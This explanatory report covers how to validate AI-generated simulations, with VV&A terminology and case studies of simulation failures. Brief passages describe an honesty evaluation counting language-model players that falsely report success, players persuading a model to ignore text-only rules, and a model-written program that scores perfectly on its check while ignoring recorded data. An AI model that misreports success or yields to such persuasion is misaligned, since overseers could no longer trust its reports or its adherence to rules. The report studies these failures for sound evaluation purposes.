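# Validating AI-generated simulations before using them for consequential decisions

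## What are AI-generated simulations, and what would validating one mean?

A simulation imitates how some part of the world behaves over time, so that people can try something without doing it to the real thing. For example, city planners simulate traffic and armed forces simulate battles. In a conventional agent-based model, which simulates many interacting people, somebody has to write the rules they follow. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of an economic agent that buys a resource when the price and its own need reach certain levels.

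In an AI-generated simulation, a generative model, usually a language model, does some of that work. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Because the text is full of people buying, quarrelling and changing their minds, the model will produce a reaction to nearly any situation described to it, without anyone having to write a rule for it.

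This makes simulators easy to build, and people now want to act on the results. Validating a simulator means finding out how accurately it represents the real world for the decision it will inform. A simulator can run without errors and produce convincing output but still be too inaccurate for that decision.

### Four kinds of simulator

Language models can simulate how different people might react to something. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has built an app called Echo that lets officials test a draft announcement on a set of AI personas, which reply as different sorts of Singaporean might. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* describes a trial on a Budget announcement about a three-year, $2 billion scheme to share the cost of raising low wages. The persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on manpower. The "critical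 intellectual" persona asked what would change structurally once the funding ended. GovTech drew the personas from transcripts of real focus groups. It calls their replies "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants them to inform modest decisions about how to word the message and what to ask the next focus group.

Simulated people are also used to study larger questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on AgentSociety, a platform that simulates whole societies of citizens. The experiments examined the effects of a universal basic income, polarisation and the shock of a hurricane. The paper's advice is similar to GovTech's, that such results can suggest hypotheses and serve as pre-tests but do not replace field experiments.

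In another kind of simulator, a language model decides what happens next. The simplest case comes from tabletop role-playing games, where one participant rules on whether the other players' actions work. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) gives that job to a language model. The model reads a summary of the scene and a player's statement, then rules that the action succeeds outright or that the player must roll dice. Some test statements describe the action in persuasive language, to check whether the wording changes the ruling, which should depend only on the action.

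Professional wargames also have an adjudicator, and the stakes are much higher. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, names planning, doctrine, policy and crisis response as the decisions at stake. Matlin worries that when language models both play the actors and adjudicate, the text they write determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the game. The attraction of using language models is mostly scale. A wargaming practitioner writes in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that a game with human players usually gets one or two runs, while a language-model version can run thousands of times with different starting conditions.

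Some wargames use language models differently. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland, pairs them with an established military simulation framework. In APL's *GenWar Sim*, adjudication is physics-based, and the language model turns a player's plain-English intentions into instructions the simulation can execute. In APL's tabletop exercises for senior commanders and civilian leaders, AI agents play advisers and adversary leaders. Which of these jobs the language model has matters a good deal for validation, because engineers can check a simulated missile's range against test firings, but nobody has an equivalent test for a ruling that a foreign government backs down.

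A language model can also write a simulation that then runs without it. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) studies such programs for factories, IT operations, pharmacies and loan offices. The language model reads records of past runs and a document setting out the rules of the process, then writes code that computes outcomes from the recorded inputs. A manager can then ask the program what-if questions, such as when a particular job would finish if one technician were away from 8:00 to 12:00 on the first day. The answers inform decisions about staffing, working hours and the rules of the process. Writing the program once costs less than having a language model reason through every question afresh, and anyone can read the code.

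The last kind is a generated environment used to test another AI system. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) shows how much researchers can control in such an environment. It uses a text adventure called "The Latent Underground", in which each game has a newly generated map with one target site and a secret token. The game engine keeps these hidden from every language model in the game. The game ends automatically when a player finds the target, so any player that stops the game early and reports success is wrong. Researchers can therefore count false reports without interpreting anything. The engine enforces the rules in code because a persuasive player can get a language model to ignore rules that exist only as text.

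Commercial versions simulate everyday situations. MatrAIx's *Simulate Before Reality* offers simulated users for testing chatbots, websites and apps before launch, and gives the example of a customer returning shoes that do not fit. Tests like these help developers decide whether an AI system is ready for release and what to fix first.

### The terms, and a traffic simulator to try them on

The vocabulary for checking simulators comes largely from defence and aerospace, and the US Department of Defense officially defines most of it in DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024). There, a model is any "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation" of a thing or process, and a simulation is "a method for implementing a model over time". AI researchers use "model" for a trained network, so "simulator" is the less ambiguous word for the whole system.

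Suppose a town's engineers have built a traffic simulator from road-sensor counts, and they want to know whether retiming the lights on the main road would shorten the weekday rush hour.

They should begin by writing down what they will use the simulator for. DoD calls this the specific intended use, a detailed statement of purpose that covers the class of problem, how the user will apply the simulator, and the type of output. The town might write that it will use the simulator to choose new signal timings for the weekday morning peak, by running each candidate timing many times and comparing average delays.

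Verification is the process of determining that a simulator and its data "accurately represent the developer's conceptual description and specifications". For a traffic simulator, engineers can check without looking at a real road whether the lights stay red for as long as the design requires and whether cars disappear at junctions.

Validation does require comparison with the real road. DoD defines it as determining the degree to which a simulator and its data are "an accurate representation of the real world", judged "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The engineers therefore need a referent, which DoD defines as "a codified body of knowledge about something being modeled or simulated". The sensor counts can serve as the referent if the engineers set some aside when building the simulator. DoD's manual for weapons testers, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation,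 and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), forbids validating a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) also accepts a similar system or a more detailed simulator as a referent, but warns that it then matters how close the similar system is to the one being modeled.

Accreditation is "the official certification" that the simulator "is acceptable for use for a specific purpose". In the town this is the transport director's signature, and it covers the retiming study and nothing else. (What the US military asks for before anyone signs is a longer story.)

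Now the council asks the engineers to use the same simulator to plan road closures for a public holiday. They have only compared it with weekday counts. On a holiday, commuters stay at home, visitors arrive who don't know the roads, and many people want to park near the parade. The simulator will still produce a forecast, with the same maps and as many decimal places as before. The forecast might be right, but the engineers have no evidence that it is.

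NASA uses the term "domain of validation", which DoD's instruction lacks, for the region of inputs where a simulator's responses "compare favorably with the referent". For the town's traffic simulator, that region is weekdays. Using the simulator beyond it is extrapolation, which NASA notes is possible within the limits where the simulator still functions. Those limits are usually much wider than the domain of validation. Whether the traffic simulator is valid therefore depends on what it is used for. The engineers could defend using it for the signal timings but not for the parade, even though the code is the same. The DoD manual likewise says that a simulation "may be considered valid under some conditions and not others".

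Extrapolating from tested conditions to untested ones is sometimes reasonable. DoD accepts extrapolation that is based on physical law or other well-established knowledge, so long as the testers understand the simulator's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. DoD also warns that a lack of live data may rule out accreditation altogether. Extrapolation is harder to justify for simulated people than for simulated aircraft, because no law as well established as those of physics connects how Singaporeans reacted to last year's Budget with how they will react to the next one.

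The remaining term is uncertainty quantification, for which DoD's instruction defers to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The manual describes it as estimating how accurately and precisely a simulation's results match the phenomena they represent. It separates statistical uncertainty, which comes from random effects and shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, an unknown error that stays the same size however many samples one takes. Running thousands of wargames reduces only the statistical uncertainty. If the language model is too quick to have governments escalate, the extra runs will measure its escalation rate more precisely, but that rate will still be too high.

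Some of the four kinds of simulator have better referents than others. A loan office has its own records. GovTech can show the same draft to Echo and to a real focus group and compare the responses. A chatbot's developers can observe how it treats real customers, but only after they release it. Wargamers studying a war that nobody has fought have only history and expert judgement, and both cover less of a scenario the more novel it is.

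### Looking right, fitting the past and predicting a change

People who call a simulation "realistic" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

People who call a simulation valid may mean that it looks plausible. This property, believability, is easy to test by showing judges the output and asking whether a person wrote it. Language models are very good at producing believable output. But *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that role-play techniques mostly optimise for staying in character and giving sensible reasons. A stand-in for a real voter or patient needs stable preferences and has to respond to incentives, including when conditions change. Plausible individuals can still form an implausible population, which judging answers one at a time would not reveal. *How well synthetic samples replicate public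 opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal.

Or they may mean that the simulator reproduces known data. This is a much better test, and for some uses it is enough. A town that wants a forecast for next Tuesday, and plans to change nothing before then, can reasonably rely on a simulator that got the last fifty Tuesdays right. Zhao and colleagues compare this kind of prediction to a barometer, whose reading helps forecast the weather but doesn't cause it.

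Most of the decisions above, though, depend on what happens after somebody intervenes: new signal timings, a wage subsidy, one technician fewer. A simulator can fit the past perfectly and still get the effects of an intervention wrong. In one loan process that Abdul-Muumin and colleagues studied, every applicant in the records took exactly one day to complete a form. A language model wrote a program for this process that ignored the recorded durations and always assumed one day. The program reproduced every recorded outcome and passed its platform's check with a perfect score. When the researchers tested what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the program's predicted time was a day late. Because the recorded duration never varied, no comparison with the records could have exposed the fault.

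With simulated people the gap can be wider, and Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) show why with two small examples in *Bias Cascade*. In the first, a policy raises the share of people who think cooperation is worthwhile from 1/4 to 3/4, among both real and simulated people. Real people cooperate only when they think it worthwhile, but the simulated people always cooperate because their training has made them agreeable. The policy therefore raises the real cooperation rate by 1/2 and leaves the simulated rate unchanged.

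In the second construction, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, and then choose again. Player 1 always repeats the first choice. Without the intervention, player 2 does too, so the pair match half the time. The intervention lets player 2 see player 1's first choice before choosing again. A human player 2 copies it, while the simulated player 2 does the opposite. In both conditions and both rounds, each player chooses 1 exactly half the time, so a check on individual behaviour would find no difference between the humans and the simulation. Yet the intervention raises the rate of matching from 1/2 to 1 among the humans and lowers it from 1/2 to 0 in the simulation, so the simulation gets the direction of the effect wrong.

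These examples show only that such failures are possible. To test whether they happen, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 30 tasks from classic human experiments. In one mode, a language model states which way an intervention will push the outcome. In the other, simulated participants act out the experiment with and without the intervention, and the researchers compare the average results. On a score for getting the direction right, the best model reached 0.847 when it stated the answer and 0.453 when the answer came from the simulated participants. Memory may explain part of the first score, since language models have likely read about classic experiments. Direction is also a lenient standard, because a finance ministry weighing a subsidy needs to know how large the effect is too.

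The natural way to check a predicted change is to compare it with a measured one. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) takes this approach. Simulated users receive a 40-post feed at each of 20 time steps. The feed is either left unaltered or changed by interventions that affect how many news posts appear, where they appear or who they come from. The researchers then compare an intervention's effect on engagement with the effect that a field experiment found in real people.

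Often no such experiment exists, which is why somebody wanted a simulator. Zhao and colleagues argue that trusting a simulator for a new intervention requires some reason to think that its mechanism produces results in roughly the way the world does. This is at least feasible with generated code, because anyone who read the loan program could see its fault. A language model playing a person has no comparable code to read, and a modeller cannot currently tell whether a result came from relevant social knowledge in the model's training or from something unrelated to the question.

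## What has gone wrong when simulations were trusted?

Engineers and governments based expensive decisions on simulations long before language models existed, and some of those decisions went badly enough to prompt public inquiries. The six cases here come from such inquiries. Successful simulations rarely prompt one, so the cases show how errors arise but not how often simulations fail.

### Columbia: a formula used on debris 400 times too large

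On the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank 81 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The crew spent the next two weeks in orbit while engineers tried to work out whether the heat shield would survive re-entry.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described their work in its report that August. Tiles covered most of the shuttle's underside, and panels of a tougher material, reinforced carbon-carbon, covered the front edge of the wings. For the tiles, the engineers used a Boeing program called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will go. Crater is a single equation:

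p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ_P are the debris's length, diameter and density. V is the debris's speed at right angles to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density, and the constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. Doubling the debris's length and diameter doubles the predicted depth. Only tests could show whether that holds for large debris.

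The largest pieces in Crater's tests had a volume of 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large, and during the flight the engineers thought it might be 640 times as large. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle. But on an earlier mission, STS-112, a piece of foam measuring roughly 4 by 5 by 12 inches, or 80 times the volume of the largest test piece, had already come loose and dented a cover on one of the boosters.

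Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. Engineers discounted this prediction partly because Crater does not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They also regarded Crater as "conservative" because it had predicted more damage in tests than occurred. But those tests used small debris, and nobody knew whether Crater would still overestimate the damage from foam that Boeing's analysts described as the size of a large cooler.

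The fatal damage was to the wing's front edge. To assess impacts there, the engineers used a similar formula that others had fitted to ice impacts in 1984. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel, and on one possible path the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. The team judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

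The engineers knew their analysis had weak support, and they wanted photographs of the wing. The board counted three separate requests for images, all unsuccessful. The team stressed to the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room how far outside its data Crater was being used. He then summarised the briefing aloud to senior managers, without the charts, and nobody at that meeting asked a technical question. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

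The engineers had compared the size of the foam with the size of the test pieces, which takes a minute, but they had no rule that a result from so far outside the domain of validation could not support a decision to do nothing. They also had no test like the one investigators ran in July 2003. Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported that the investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a wing panel from another shuttle, and it punched a hole 16 inches across. An earlier shot, in which only a corner of the block struck the panel, had merely cracked it. NASA could have run the same test years before. The accident led NASA to write its standard for models and simulations.

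### Sleipner A: a wrong calculation that nobody repeated

The engineers of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, were using their software for its intended purpose, and it had already been used for earlier platforms of the same type. The platform was to stand on a concrete base 110 metres high, made of 24 hollow cells. The small triangular gaps where the cells met, called tricells, filled with water as the base was lowered, so their walls had to withstand the pressure. The designers could not just make all the walls thicker, because then the base might not float.

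The designers of the Sleipner structure used finite-element analysis to calculate how much force each part would have to bear. This method divides a structure into small pieces, 23,000 in this case, and calculates the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported from the owner's investigation that, in the critical walls, the calculated shear forces, which push neighbouring parts of a wall past each other, were only 53% of the correct values.

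On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering the base into a fjord when they heard a loud bang and then what sounded like a waterfall. The base sank within 18 minutes.

Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, found that the design rules also overestimated the wall's strength, which made the first error worse. By those rules, the wall should have held until the water pressure reached the equivalent of 120 metres of depth, but it failed at about 65. After the accident, two of them ran a more realistic analysis of the wall as built, which predicted failure at 62 metres, so a good simulation could have caught the problem.

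The engineers did check results by hand. The software tested several thousand locations under several hundred loads and listed the critical ones. But it underestimated the forces and overestimated the strength, so it never listed the ends of the tricell walls, and the engineers checked only the locations on the list. Reviewers who read only the runs a simulator flags as unusual have the same problem, and should also read some of the others.

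This was mainly a failure of verification, since the software's own calculations were wrong. Collins and colleagues note that "expensive and very formal" quality assurance missed the error, and they recommend that engineers always calculate the main quantities with simple hand methods. The owner's investigators found few independent evaluations of the results. They added that correct forces would not have been enough, because the joint between the walls needed a separate detailed analysis. According to Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder later confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections.

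Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million. Fixing the software would have taken too long, so the engineers designed the replacement by hand, as they had 20 years before, and the new one floated.

### Starliner: a mission tested in pieces

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew to show that it could dock with the International Space Station. To check that the flight software could manage the whole trip, Boeing had tested it in short segments and had never run a single simulation from launch to docking, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. In flight, the capsule's clock was wrong by 11 hours, the thrusters did not fire when they should have, and Starliner never reached the station.

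Segmented tests could miss this because the testers supply each segment's starting state, including the time on the clock. If the software would have got the time wrong in an earlier segment, testing the later one won't reveal the error.

Boeing had also tested the software without the real service module, the section of the spacecraft that carries most of its engines. It used an emulator instead, a program that imitates a piece of hardware. The emulator had flaws, so the tests missed a second software defect, which could have led to the loss of the vehicle. Boeing was using the emulator as the referent for its software, so the emulator itself needed validating, but nobody had compared it closely enough with the module.

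The capsule landed safely, and AVweb's *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review* reports that Boeing agreed to repeat the flight at no cost to taxpayers. The joint review team made 80 recommendations, most notably to run an end-to-end test before each flight with as much of the real hardware as possible. Such a test would probably have exposed the clock error, but it would not find every problem. Starliner's later crewed flight also ran into trouble, and Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures and gaps in qualification, the testing that shows hardware is fit to fly.

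### Boeing 737 MAX: imaginary pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Certifying the aircraft included assessing how dangerous it would be if MCAS did this when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, which made the hazard look manageable.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. In each case MCAS had activated when it should not have, and the pilots were also facing several other alarms and alerts. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

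Aerospace America notes that Boeing did not at first put pilots in a flight simulator, trigger the fault with every alert that would really come with it, and see what they did. The NTSB recommended tests of this kind, which should consider how an average pilot might react. The Federal Aviation Administration shares the blame because, according to the NTSB, its guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' reactions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

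This case is the closest of the six to a language-model simulator, because the part that failed was a prediction about people. Boeing's assumption may well have been reasonable for a pilot dealing with one fault in a quiet cockpit, but Boeing wrongly extended it to a cockpit full of alarms. A language model playing the pilot would need the same comparison with real pilots.

### Millennium Challenge 2002: an unwelcome result, reversed

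The decision-makers in the earlier cases accepted the simulation they had, but the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, changed theirs while it was running.

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million military exercise that combined live troops with simulated ones. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations. The command wanted to know whether a US force could carry out "Rapid Decisive Operations", its new concept for fighting wars. The US side was called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a fictional adversary in 2007.

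Blue sent an ultimatum, and Van Riper attacked with aircraft, ships and missiles together before it expired. According to the National Security Archive (2024), his forces launched attacks from commercial ships and used other unconventional means, and the simulated US battle group lost in ten minutes. The Archive, a research organisation, obtained Van Riper's own report through a declassification request.

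According to that report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged, ship by ship, what the missiles would have done. The losses he counted included major warships and amphibious ships. The exercise's controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. They reached that figure by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

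A fault in the simulation stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the navy officer removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by just one ship, so the fault gives little support to the possible defence that the simulation had exaggerated Red's success.

From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's simulated forces, bypassing Van Riper. One order was for Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If the strikes did not destroy enough of the defences, the controllers would switch off the rest. Later, Blue could not assemble enough force to take four islands, so the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. They also refused to let Red use chemical weapons, which were part of its strategy, and for most of the exercise Red could not start an attack at night.

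Van Riper was an angry participant, and his report is one side's account. The controllers had practical reasons for much of this. Refloating the fleet was sensible if the aim was to give people practice, because real troops and aircraft were waiting to take part, and thousands of people would have learned very little from an exercise that ended on the first day of fighting. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer said that Red was restricted to facilitate the experiment.

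Scripting is a problem if the aim is to find out whether the concept works, and the command also used the exercise for that. A spokesman said afterwards that it had validated the major concepts, and the final report calls it the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But for the last stretch, the controllers had written the moves of Blue's opponent. In his report, Van Riper found it hard to see how any scripted event could be used to assess the concepts.

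The ten-minute defeat is not a reliable forecast either. Van Riper himself thought the exercise was too coarse to show what difference most of its modelling errors made. One error whose effect it could show favoured Blue, which fired 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

The organisers should have recorded every intervention and set a rule before the start that results produced by an intervention could not count as evidence for the concept. They should also have written down what outcome would count against the concept. These precautions matter at least as much for wargames played by language models, where anyone can delete an unwelcome run and start another.

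### The West Coast franchise and the AQuA Book

In 2012 the UK's Department for Transport was choosing a company to run trains on the InterCity West Coast line. Passenger revenue depends heavily on the economy, so the winner might abandon the contract in a recession. The department therefore required a "subordinated loan facility", money from the operator's parent company that the operator would forfeit if it left. The department used modelling to calculate how much each bidder should provide.

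In August, the government chose FirstGroup to run the line. On 3 October it cancelled the competition after finding what *The Laidlaw Inquiry* calls "significant technical flaws" in how it had been run. Virgin kept the line for another two years, and the government expected to pay about £40 million to refund the four bidders' costs, as Out-Law News reported.

Sam Laidlaw, a businessman and non-executive director of the department, led the inquiry. According to RailUK, he found that the department had used a flawed and inconsistent method to tell bidders how much risk capital they would need. The Laidlaw Inquiry's appendices show that part of this method, the GDP Resilience Model, assumed that revenue would change by 1.4% for each 1% change in national income per person, while the bidders' base case used 1.8%. If income came in 5% below forecast, revenue would fall by 7% under the first assumption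 and 9% under the second. The difference is not necessarily a mistake, because analysts can convert one basis into another. For example, the appendices relate the model's 1.4 to the 1.25 used in the franchise agreement. But somebody has to check the conversions, and in this case the loan depended on them.

The modelling was only part of the problem. Mondaq's *Intercity West Coast Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* points out that the competition was the first to use a new way of sharing risk between operator and government. Bidders did not have enough information to predict the size of the loan. Officials knew the process lacked transparency but carried on, accepting the risk that a bidder would challenge it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *DfT was aware of risk of legal challenge over West Coast franchise*. Forster (2012) reports in *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast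 story* that the rail minister approved the award without being told how the loan had been calculated. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) found unclear responsibilities, stretched resources and inadequate quality assurance.

A competent analyst from outside the team, with time to recalculate one bidder's loan from start to finish, would have had a good chance of finding the errors before the award.

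After the cancellation, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed how the whole government checked its models. His review led to guidance for analysts, first published in 2015. The civil service's Government Analysis Function publishes the current edition, *The AQuA Book* (2025; AQuA stands for Analytical Quality Assurance).

The book divides responsibility for any piece of analysis into four roles, each held by a person or group. The commissioner asks for the analysis and says what it is for, the analyst does the work, the assurer checks it, and the approver confirms that the checking was adequate. On small jobs one person may hold several of these roles, but one of the book's few absolute rules is that the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

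The more that depends on an analysis, and the more complex or new its method, the more checking it needs, from a colleague's review up to an external audit. Reused work needs a fresh check that its method and assumptions suit the new question. Analysts should keep a log of who made each assumption, why, who signed it off and how much it affects the result. If they run out of time, they should say so and state what they did not check. These steps would have helped the rail minister, who could have asked to see the log.

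The book defines validation more loosely than the US Department of Defense does. Under the book's definition, an analysis is valid if it meets its users' needs, and comparison with the real world is not always required. This suits a department that has to plan for a recession that hasn't happened, but it also means a model can be validated by expert judgement alone.

The 2025 edition adds guidance on "black box" models, whose workings people cannot see or easily explain. It usually classes AI models this way. Because an assurer can't follow the model's reasoning line by line, assurance depends more on the design of the analysis and on experts who check the output. The book recommends testing a model on data that wasn't used to build it, asking what data went into any pretrained model, and setting up automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. It does not set a minimum score for models. For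 generative AI, it suggests measuring how close the output comes to known correct answers, but no such answers exist for a policy that nobody has tried.

Having the guidance does not guarantee that checks work, either. The book reports that the Department for Education made an error in the schools funding formula for 2024-25 that its quality assurance did not detect. The department commissioned and published an independent review.

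The table lists the main error in each case and the check that would have had the best chance of exposing it.

| Case | Type of error | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia, 2003 | Extrapolation: debris 400 times larger than the test pieces | Impact tests with large foam, and a rule against relying on results from so far outside the tested range |
| Sleipner A, 1991 | Verification: calculated shear forces 47% too low | Independent hand calculation, including places the software had not flagged |
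| Starliner, 2019 | Incomplete test: separate segments and a flawed emulator | One simulated mission from launch to docking, with real hardware |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Untested assumption about how people respond | Simulator trials with typical pilots and all the alerts |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Interference: controllers changed results and scripted the opponent | Rules fixed in advance on which results count, and a log of interventions |
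| West Coast franchise, 2012 | Flawed and inconsistent modelling | Recalculation by an analyst outside the team before the award |

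## How does the US military clear a simulation for use?

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a formal procedure, called verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A), for catching errors like these before anyone relies on a simulation. DoD Instruction 5000.61 requires VV&A for any simulation that supports the department's decisions. DoD Manual 5000.102, for weapons testers, adds stricter rules for simulations that stand in for weapons tests.

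### The steps, for a missile trainer

*Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) works through the procedure for a hypothetical simulator for training crews on a new surface-to-air missile system. Hall and Turner are contractors who support the Navy's VV&A office, and they adapted the simulator's figures from real tests.

The team starts by stating the simulation's intended use. "I need a missile flyout model" is too vague because it doesn't specify which trajectories the simulator has to produce, under what conditions, or in how much detail. The statement can be short. DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, a guide from the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, gives the example of a "Big Weapon Model" that testers will use to estimate how far a weapon misses its target in one named test. The example also notes one limitation, that the model leaves out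 enemy countermeasures.

The team next sets the acceptance criteria. The main danger with the missile trainer is that crews learn the wrong limits. An operator who overestimates the missile's range will fire at targets it can't hit, and one who underestimates it will let reachable targets go past. So it may be enough for the simulator to show correctly whether each target is in range and get the flight time roughly right. The team should write these criteria down before looking at any results, because afterwards it is very easy to decide that whatever accuracy the simulator achieved was enough.

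The team then reviews the evidence it already has, such as software tests and user manuals, and identifies which gaps could mislead a crew. It plans verification and validation to cover only those gaps.

The next step is to collect live data. The people who will compare it with the simulation need to help plan the test, or the instruments may not record what they need. In one comparison that Hall and Turner describe, the real missile and the simulated one both missed the target, but the simulated one missed by half as much and took a very different path. The miss distances alone could not explain why, so the team compared individual parts of the simulator with the test data. For a few seconds the real missile's accelerometers had given implausible readings, perhaps because of vibration, and the simulator was probably more accurate than the test data. When the team then fed the real missile's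 guidance commands into the simulator, the simulated missile still flew too low, which suggested an error in the simulated thrust or drag.

When there is little live data to compare with, as is often the case, the team can compare the simulator with a more established one, as Hall and Turner did for how air absorbs infrared light, or ask experts whether the results look right. Expert reviewers can easily end up judging only whether the results are believable. To prevent this, Hall and Turner give the experts whatever test data exist, show them how the output changes as the inputs change, and have them judge the output against the written criteria. In their example, the experts recommended using the trainer, with several limitations.

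Finally, the team reports its results, and a named authority decides whether to accredit the simulator. The authority can accredit it fully, accredit it with limitations or modifications, refuse, or pay for more work before deciding. A new use needs a new accreditation, though the old evidence may shorten the process.

### Who writes what, and who decides

The organisation that develops, modifies or uses a simulator has to provide the resources for verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A). At a minimum, DoD wants a record of the version, the intended use, the criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the simulator's limitations, and who made the decision. The version matters because a software update can change the results.

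*MIL-STD-3022, Department of Defense Standard Practice* (2008) provides templates for four documents. Different groups usually write these documents at different times, so the templates share a framework and much of their content. The table shows who writes each document for a simulator that will support an operational test.

| Document | Written by | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation plan | The agency running the test | Acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty is acceptable |
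| V&V plan | The simulator's manager | Conditions to cover, live data to collect, methods of comparison |
| V&V report | The simulator's manager | Results, uncertainty, limitations and the live data used |
| Accreditation report | The agency running the test | The decision, the criteria behind it and what the uncertainty means for the intended use |

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the final validation authority for how any DoD simulation represents foreign forces and their capabilities. The Navy has the final say on how its own ships are represented in widely shared simulations, but not on how good an opposing navy's missiles are. This division is sensible because a weak opponent makes any weapon look good. DIA's approval is not enough to clear a simulation for use, because the test agency still has to decide whether to accredit the threat model for its own test.

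### Stricter rules for weapons tests

Operational testers check whether a weapon works in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. Live-fire testers check how well it destroys targets and survives attack. Some of these tests would be too dangerous or too large to carry out, or would need enemy weapons that the testers don't have. DoD allows testers to use simulation in these cases, under the rules in Manual 5000.102.

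The test agency first has to set its acceptance criteria. The simulator's managers then repeatedly predict the result of a live test, compare the prediction with what happened, and use the new data to improve the simulator. They start with components and work up to the whole weapon.

The cycle has a catch, because DoD's ban on validating a simulator with the data used to create, fit or train it covers these new data too. Suppose engineers adjust the simulated missile's drag until its flights match ten test firings. The match is now guaranteed, so it says very little about the eleventh firing. If the real error was in the thrust, the adjustment has only hidden it, and it may reappear at another speed or altitude. To validate the adjusted simulator, the engineers need new firings or some that they set aside at the start. Live data therefore gets used up, and missile firings are expensive. (It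 is much less clear how anyone would apply this rule to a language model that has read accounts of most well-known events.)

DoD also wants testers to justify how much data they collect, for example with a power analysis. This is a calculation of the smallest number of tests that would reliably reveal an error of a given size. For a simple case, a standard formula is:

n ≈ 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

Here n is the number of live firings, σ is the standard deviation of the miss distance across firings, and δ is the smallest error in the simulator's average miss distance that the testers want to catch. The constant 7.84 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing an error of size δ. The formula assumes the testers have run the simulator often enough to know its average almost exactly.

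If σ is 4 metres, a team needs about 8 firings to detect an error of 4 metres and about 32 to detect one of 2 metres. A team that fires three missiles and finds no significant difference has learned very little, because three firings would fail to detect even the 4-metre error more than half the time.

The testers' choice of conditions also matters. In a space-filling design, they spread the tests across the whole range of speeds, altitudes and distances instead of clustering them around typical values. In its guide, DOT&E warns against relying on data from the middle of a weapon's range of conditions. It also warns against averaging the validation results, because a simulator that is too optimistic at long range and too pessimistic at short range can look accurate on average.

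Every validation report has to give separate numerical estimates of statistical and systematic uncertainty. When there is no live data to compare with, DoD still requires the estimates but accepts rough ones. An estimate of systematic error without live data is little more than an informed guess, but other people can at least argue with it.

When nobody can test the whole weapon, testers may break the simulator into parts and validate each part and every connection between them, using laboratory tests where necessary. Boeing's Starliner tests, which covered the mission in separate segments, show the risk of this fallback. DOT&E's guide treats validating every component as less important than checking whether the parts and the environment together represent the real system.

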